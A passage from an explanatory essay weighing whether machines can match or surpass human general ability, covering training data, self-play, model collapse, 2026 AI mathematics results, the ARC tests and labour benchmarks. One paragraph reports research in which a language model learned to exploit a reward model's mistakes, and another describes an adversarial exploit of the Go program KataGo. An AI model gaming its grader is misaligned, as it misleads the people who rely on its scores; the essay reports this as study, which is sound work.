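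Much of the human contribution is paid work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a model it announced in 2022. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. The work has since become an industry. Reuters reported that one supplier, Surge AI, had over a billion dollars in revenue in 2024. In October 2025 another, Mercor, said it was paying over 1.5 million dollars a day to more than 30,000 contractors, many of them doctors, lawyers and other specialists. Developers would be unlikely to spend so much if they could build their models without this help.

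This is strong evidence that current models depend on people, but not that machines can never go beyond them. Farrell and colleagues limit their claim to current methods, and write that there is no reason in principle why an artificial system could not find things out for itself, since human brains do. The data objection also doesn't show that machines can't reach human level. People have written down much of what the best doctors and engineers know, so a machine that passed all of it on perfectly might outdo a typical adult at most written work without originating anything. To rule that out, the objection also needs H3, the claim that much of what matters never gets into the data.

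### Can processing add information?

Besides the limit on what a program can output, information theory has a result about data that seems to support H2. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin where you can't see it, and a witness who is right 90% of the time tells you how it landed. Before the report you lack one bit of information about the coin. The report supplies about 0.53 bits, since it leaves some doubt. You can copy the report, translate it or feed it to a supercomputer, but you will never learn more about the coin from it than those 0.53 bits. In general, if $X$ is data about some source $W$, and $Y$ is anything produced by processing $X$ alone, then

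$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality.

In Mind Matters' *Artificial intelligence is impossible*, the engineer Eric Holloway uses a closely related law, due to Leonid Levin, to argue against AI altogether:

1. No combination of random and deterministic processing can increase mutual information.
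2. A computer does nothing except random and deterministic processing.
3. Human minds do create mutual information. For example, someone who designs a sign for a fork in the road enables travellers to find their way home.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

The problem is in step 3. The designer knows which road leads home because she has looked at a map or driven there, so her information came from the roads. Without any information from them, her sign would be a guess. The inequality applies to her just as it does to a computer, and a computer with a camera could survey the roads too.

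The inequality also does not rule out learning more by gathering new data. If a second witness, also right 90% of the time, reports on the coin independently, the two reports together supply about 0.74 bits. An experiment, such as rerunning software after changing it, is like a second witness, because its result may not have been in the training data.

Turing pointed out that working out consequences can be useful even without new data. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. In information theory, anyone who knows the number already has full information about the primes, because only one pair is possible. Most people would still need some time to find 83 and 97, and for a number with a thousand digits, nobody knows a method that would finish in a practical amount of time. Information theory doesn't account for this time because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

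Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to measure information for observers whose computing power is limited. Take some data $X$ and consider every program $P$ that can predict it within a fixed time. The best program is the one that minimises

$$|P| + E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's *epiplexity*. It measures how much structure the observer can learn, whereas the second term measures what looks random to that observer.

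They illustrated the idea with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A rule decides each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three such rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. All three rules are equally short, but the results were very different:

| Rule | What happened in training | What the computation had produced |
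|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model learned to predict the last row quickly | Little of any kind |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Apparent randomness, with nothing to learn |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | A mixture of randomness and learnable structure |

So a short rule and some computation can produce structure that takes a learner a long time to master. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure is useful, and they can only estimate epiplexity with the particular networks they train. But every person and every computer has limited time, so the data-processing inequality doesn't mean that they gain nothing by thinking.

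A model can also outdo each of the people it learned from by pooling what they know. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on chess games between weak amateurs, rated below 1000. When it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, it played at about 1500. Choosing moves this way works like a vote among the players, so the network tends to avoid mistakes that only a few of them make. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The gain disappears when everyone makes the same mistakes. A network trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety in the data.

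### Systems that teach themselves

Pooling still starts from human examples, but some systems have done without them, or nearly so. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called R1-Zero to solve problems without showing it any worked solutions. The same year, Andrew Zhao and colleagues published Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model also generates its own problems.

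| System | Training | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | Won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol | Rules and symmetries of Go, network design, search method, learning rule |
| AlphaZero | 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 13 days for Go | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish | The same, without the symmetries, for three games |
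| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Trial and reward on problems with checkable answers | Rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a school mathematics competition | A language model pretrained on human text, the problems and answers, the scoring rule |
| Absolute Zero | Trial and reward on problems it set itself | Narrowly beat similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems | A pretrained model, three types of programming task, a program to check answers, the scoring rule |

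AlphaGo Zero began by placing stones at random. At each turn it used its network to search ahead, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game, which improved the next search. The DeepMind team also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting what experts would play, but this didn't make it the stronger player, and within a day the self-taught network could beat it.

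The training times are a little misleading, because AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips just to generate its games. But nobody had to give it any examples of good play. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess games and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that called for those ideas.

People supplied the rules of chess, and those rules already determine the best way to play, as they do in checkers. Most problems don't come with a complete set of rules that a computer can run millions of times in an afternoon, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that the same method would work for law or nursing.

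Language models handle a far wider range of tasks, but they start from human text. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, although nobody had shown it how. It also wrote badly and mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought back human-readable examples for the version it released for general use.

Researchers disagree about how much such training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model that solves a problem in 1% of tries has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. When they gave the original models hundreds of tries at each problem, these models solved as many problems as the versions trained by trial and reward, or more. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models to solve in fewer tries what they could already solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia responded by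 training a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many tries it got. Both findings can be right, because training may improve existing skills at first and add new ones only if it continues for longer.

In Absolute Zero, the model writes small programs and then answers questions about them, such as what a program will print for a given input. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The model gets no reward for setting a problem it never solves. Otherwise, the less often it solves a problem, the more reward it gets for setting it. For example, if it solves a problem in one try out of eight, it gets 7/8 of the maximum reward.

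Without such a check, self-teaching quickly becomes less reliable. Chengsong Huang and colleagues built a similar system, R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets mathematics problems and another copy solves them. No program checked the answers, so the system treated the solver's most common answer as correct and trained on it. As the problems grew harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, though the model still improved.

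### Model collapse and the supply of text

The same worry applies to the internet as a whole, because errors could build up if models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 how this can happen, and named it model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

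When each model learns from the previous model's output, it gets only a sample of what that model could produce, so rare cases drop out and never return. Suppose a model uses 100 people's heights to estimate how much heights vary, the next model learns from 100 heights generated by the first, and so on. With the simplest estimate, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per generation. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variance is left on average, and the very tall and very short have almost disappeared.

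This requires each generation to throw away the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then studied what happens if developers keep everything and add the generated data to it. For a simple statistical model, they could calculate the error exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error after $n$ generations is $n$ times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is

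$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

so it never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Model collapse is therefore a reason to keep human data and label it carefully, but it is not a law that machines must degrade when they learn from machines.

Human text is limited, though. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, including some written by earlier Qwen models.

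Generated text seems to help most when it does something the original didn't. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, compared two ways of teaching a model facts from the same reference text. A model trained on the original ten times answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly, while one trained on ten different rewordings once each got 28.9%. The rewordings can't have added any facts, but they made the facts easier to learn. This fits Finzi and colleagues' account of limited observers.

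Checked answers are better still, because checking removes errors that would otherwise build up. The Czech business article *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, from e15, describes verified mathematical proofs as ideal training data for this reason. By the autumn of 2026, developers had plenty of such proofs.

### New mathematics in 2026

An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of H2, provided it really is unsolved, because nobody can have put the answer into the machine. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed. That was useful,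 but it is what a cultural technology would do.

The next claim held up much better. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had found better ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems.

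Ten more results followed on 1 August, each with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A press release is therefore a poor guide to how much of a proof is new. Using other people's ideas doesn't make the results wrong or even unoriginal, though, since mathematicians do it all the time.

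Epoch AI designed a fairer test and published the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). For the test, Bloom chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In extra attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The full set of attempts cost over $220,000.

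One of the five was the first problem on Bloom's list. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős suspected that for $n$ numbers with this property, the largest could never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved him wrong in two of four attempts, and the two successful attempts cost 405 dollars and 1,384 dollars.

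People gave the models a lot of help here too, by choosing the problems, translating them into Lean or checking the translation, and providing software for calculations and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. But they could not supply the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the models could not have learned the solutions in training because none existed. By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them.

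Many of those solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results came from one fixed procedure. The best known is a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It did not follow that procedure, and a person edited the text. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who thought that a human author would have won a Fields Medal for the result. e15 reports that the release settled 16 problems that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin had worked on for years.

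At the end of November, it was still unclear how much of this was correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that it revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) cites a count of only 127 papers with Lean proofs, perhaps because it counts papers and not results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems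 the model had failed to solve.

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement means what the original problem asked, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the company may have two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

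The question of meaning is sharper for OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In October the company announced that its model had proved the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another million-dollar problem. After the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof established only a weak kind of existence that the prize rules explicitly exclude. Confirming the proof by computer can't settle whether the press release described it fairly.

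Even if a quarter of the October results turned out to be wrong, hundreds of manuscripts would remain, and people have already checked the unit-distance proof and accepted it. These results are hard to reconcile with H2. Much of what mathematicians do is recombine known methods until they answer a question that defeated the experts, and the model may have produced many of its proofs the same way, using methods people had invented. The results also count against the prediction by Farrell and colleagues that models do worst in new situations, at least in a field where the models can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail.

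It is less clear who posed the problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. Several mathematicians thought some of the problems were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have come up with, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. Infobae says that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the work of posing problems, which people still did in the tests of AI research agents.

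### Where nobody can check the answer

In both the self-taught systems and the mathematical results, attempts could be judged without a person. The rules of Go determine who has won, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. A computer can therefore make millions of attempts, learn from the few that succeed, and keep improving after it has passed the people who built it.

Most professional work has no such test. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a history book is fair, or whether a custody arrangement will be good for the children. Sometimes a test exists but takes too long. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment prevents heart attacks may have to follow thousands of patients for five years, and a machine would have to wait as well.

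Developers then fall back on human judgement. They collect people's ratings of a model's output, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the first model for output that the second rates highly. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of too much of this training. They used a large model in place of the human judge, so that they could collect as many ratings as they liked, and trained smaller models to predict its ratings. As they trained a language model to score highly with a smaller model, the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell, because the language model had learned to exploit the smaller model's mistakes.

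Judging answers more carefully requires the human labour that the self-taught systems avoided. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers to 5,000 conversations. A model can learn from criteria like these, but if the doctors share a mistaken belief, it will learn that belief too.

Mathematics itself has parts that no program can check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, reports that a colleague found one of his favourite problems in the October release. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean cannot judge whether a proof is clear or a theorem is worth having, and the models have improved much faster at what Lean can check.

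The mathematical results therefore don't show that machines will soon do equally well at everything else. But machines may still reach human level where answers can't be checked automatically, because people also work without such checks. A family judge, for example, seldom learns how the children in her cases turned out. She acquired her skill from teachers, colleagues, written cases and occasional feedback, much of which is available to a machine. Without a reliable test, it may be very hard for a machine to become much better than the best human judges, but ratings from good judges might be enough for it to match an ordinary one.

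## Does superhuman skill at some tasks show general ability?

A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, another beat a Go champion in 2016, and by 2026 language models were answering mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer. These results don't prove that a machine could run a school or defend someone in court. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at long division for half a century, but they have no general ability.

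Sceptics conclude that wins at narrow tasks have brought machines no nearer to general intelligence, and that forecasters should ignore such wins however many there are. Many people who think human-level AI is possible agree that these wins don't prove generality, and rely on other evidence, such as the existence of the brain or the range of tasks that one system can learn. For example, the AI researcher François Chollet has criticised the use of games as a measure of intelligence for years, and has also co-founded a company that aims to build AGI.

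The sceptics' conclusion is harder to defend, because a win that does not prove general ability can still come from a method that leads towards it.

### What Deep Blue showed

Early AI researchers expected skill at chess to show more general ability than it did. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

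IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by 3½ points to 2½, which showed that a machine can play at that level without general intelligence. It examined up to 200 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips and scored positions on about 8,000 features. Engineers advised by grandmasters had tuned many of the weights by hand. Deep Blue could not play draughts or discuss poetry. People had assumed that chess needs general intelligence because they use theirs to play it.

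Erik Larson, a computer scientist, extended this lesson to AI as a whole in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review in The New Atlantis, he regards games as closed worlds, where the rules never change and the goal is given. In chess and Go, both players can also see the whole board. A busy street has no fixed rules and no single goal. Larson thinks coping with it takes *abduction*, which means guessing at an explanation nobody has supplied. His example is Edgar Allan Poe's detective, who works out from a few odd clues that the murderer was an orangutan. Machine learning finds regularities in data, and Larson argued that nobody knew how to get from finding regularities to abduction.

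Larson is right about Deep Blue, whose skill and most of whose engineering were useless outside chess. AlphaZero's skill at Go didn't transfer to chess either, but the same training procedure taught it both games, and developers now use trial and reward to train language models. Larson himself calls it a "scientific unknown" whether general AI will ever arrive, so even if he is right about games, his argument doesn't support a forecast that it never will.

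### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A superhuman program may not have fully mastered even its own game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

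Its best trick works like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring.
2. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo misjudges groups that form a closed loop and treats the ring as safe, so it doesn't defend it.
4. By the time KataGo reacts, the attacker can capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including extra training on positions from the attack. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

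Beginners at Go learn in their first lesson that a surrounded group is in danger. The program KataGo had not learned this rule, although what it had learned worked better than any human's judgement in the positions that normally arise. Its record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this gap, so a high average score is a poor guide to how a system will do in unusual situations.

People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. But a professional Go player who lost to the same trick twice would watch for it in the third game, whereas KataGo doesn't learn from a defeat until someone retrains it.

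### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how much skill it has. In words, and leaving out some weights, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over many tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

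The difficulty of generalising depends on how much the task differs from anything the system has already encountered. A program that looks up the best reply to each of the 5,478 possible positions in noughts and crosses plays perfectly, but it scores zero because it never has to generalise.

Developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or more experience. Deep Blue relied mostly on built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had much less of that but played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Chollet concludes that with unlimited knowledge or experience, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises at all.

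*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarizes Chollet's measure of intelligence as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed. It adds that generality is a matter of degree on this definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that a concept as broad as intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

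A machine trained in every cognitive skill that people have would perform at human level, however much training it needed. In practice, developers can't train a machine in every skill, because many tasks are new or specific to one place. A new employee picks up her firm's odd filing system in a week, but no developer has a million examples of it. Efficient learning matters to human-level performance mainly because of tasks like these, which nobody can prepare a machine for.

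### The ARC puzzles

To measure this kind of learning, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved around 20% of the puzzles, and for years language models did badly however large they became. That changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

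ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) contrasts language models' scores of over 90% on many parts of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, with scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It concludes that broad knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems are separate challenges. That may well be true, but the ARC-AGI-2 figure was already out of date, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77% in February 2026.

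The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, whether or not the aim is to beat the test. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt didn't explain the code. Yet *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Many of the puzzles are public, so this doesn't show that it had seen the hidden ones.

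### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win, so she has to experiment, guess the rules and the goal, and then plan. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can bump into each other. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

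The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

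A player's score on each completed level depends on how many actions it took:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the machine took}}\right)^2$$

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level. A machine that takes twice as many actions scores 25% on that level, and the foundation stops it if it takes five times as many. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a machine that finishes only the first level, as efficiently as people do, scores 1/15, or about 6.7%.

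The foundation keeps most of the games private to prevent practice, and it designed the private ones to differ from the 25 public ones. The scores below are for a set of 55 games that it uses to test commercial models.

| When | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (the best at release) | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
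| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's context tools | 99.9% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's context tools also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condense the record when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models were tested under different conditions. Under the same conditions, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. But the 99.9% may be fairer for a comparison with people, because they also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

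According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with OpenAI's tools needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games, but it was wrong, at least for games of this kind. The 99.9% run, however, cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus a $5 bonus if they finished it.

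Astra also invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. Working out hidden rules from a few observations looks a lot like abduction, which Larson thought nobody knew how to build into a machine. But the games were still closed worlds.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, their rules involve no chance, and each has a definite goal, unlike most problems people face. Practice may also explain part of the result, because a developer could train a model on thousands of home-made games in the same style, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did. The private games differ from the public ones, so practice is less likely to be the whole explanation. On balance, the result is good evidence that machines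 can learn some unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people, but weak evidence of how they would do on tasks that last for months or have no clear end.

### When a machine fails at something easy

Failure at one task is just as weak a guide to general ability. In 2024 many chatbots miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", partly because they receive text as tokens, not letters. The mistake was almost no guide to whether they could summarise a contract. Similarly, some people with normal intelligence cannot recognise faces, even those of their own family.

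Sometimes a model scores badly because of how it is tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at ARC-AGI-3 when it could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the software with those settings, so it had a motive to recommend them, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large gain from the same changes.

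A sceptic who points to a single failure therefore has to show that its cause would affect many other tasks. KataGo's blind spot affects only Go, whereas an inability to remember last week's work would matter in almost every job.

### Do machine abilities rise together?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence is not a single quantity. He said that minds combine many separate abilities, so a machine can be far ahead of people in one while lacking the others. Among people, however, those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared part of this performance the general factor, or *g*.

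Language models show a similar pattern. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of dozens of openly available models on standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, so one overall number would predict most of a model's results fairly well. But when Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023, they needed three factors to describe the results: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

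Models differ greatly in size and in how much text they were trained on, and increasing either tends to raise every score. The common factor may reflect little more than these differences. It also describes how models differ from each other, not how they compare with people, so it would not reveal a weakness they all share.

Even so, language models differ from chess machines in that their skills tend to improve together. A better language model is usually better at translation, programming and law exams, whereas improving Deep Blue's chess would not have made it any better at translation. A language model's score on one of these tasks is therefore some evidence of its ability at the others.

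### Ten kinds of mental ability

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult. They measure breadth with ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 would mean AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
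| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but both scored zero for storing new memories. A chatbot can use notes from earlier conversations, but its network does not change as it works, so it does not improve with practice as an employee does.

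In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, and objects to giving every ability the same weight. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average, which lets strengths make up for gaps, and proposes a measure that penalises uneven profiles. The choice of average makes a large difference. GPT-5's geometric mean, found by multiplying its ten scores together and taking the tenth root, is zero because at least one of the scores is zero.

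That seems too harsh. Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy, could hardly form any new long-term memories afterwards. He still scored above average on an intelligence test and could hold a conversation. But he couldn't live on his own, and no firm would have trusted him with a long project. A machine with the same memory impairment might have a good deal of general intelligence and still fall well short of human level at most jobs.

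Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in taking the list of abilities from older research, because nobody can then drop an ability after seeing that machines do badly at it. He also notes that the list measures how many areas a system covers, not how well its abilities hold up in new conditions. KataGo, for example, would have passed any ordinary test of Go, even though its skill did not hold up against unusual strategies.

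### Paid work

Another way to measure breadth is to give machines jobs that people have paid for. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the machine's work with the professional's, and count it as a success only if a client would find it at least as good.

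The best system managed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects instead of 6. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, an earlier figure from when the judges had finished only 218 projects.)

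In July the best system still failed at about five projects in six, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was as capable as people in every area. But no single person could do all 240 projects either. An architect would probably fail at the animations and the music, and nobody has measured how many of the projects one good freelancer could finish. The index compares one machine with many specialists, which sets a much higher standard than comparing it with a typical adult.

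Success also didn't become rarer as projects got longer, whereas it did in METR's software tasks. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. So it is risky to predict how a machine will do at one kind of work from how it does at another.

Two tests with different scoring give higher numbers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry, chosen so that the results can be checked, and the best system on its leaderboard passes 45.9% of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their own research institute's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the available marks. In an earlier trial by a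 colleague, Anson Ho, AI had failed at every task. But scoring 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, because a report with one serious error may be useless.

Even a perfect score on tests like these would not show that a machine could do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index, and found the tasks well defined and largely self-contained. Real jobs also involve finding out what the client wants, dealing with colleagues and noticing when the plan has to change.

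### Can anyone trust the scores?

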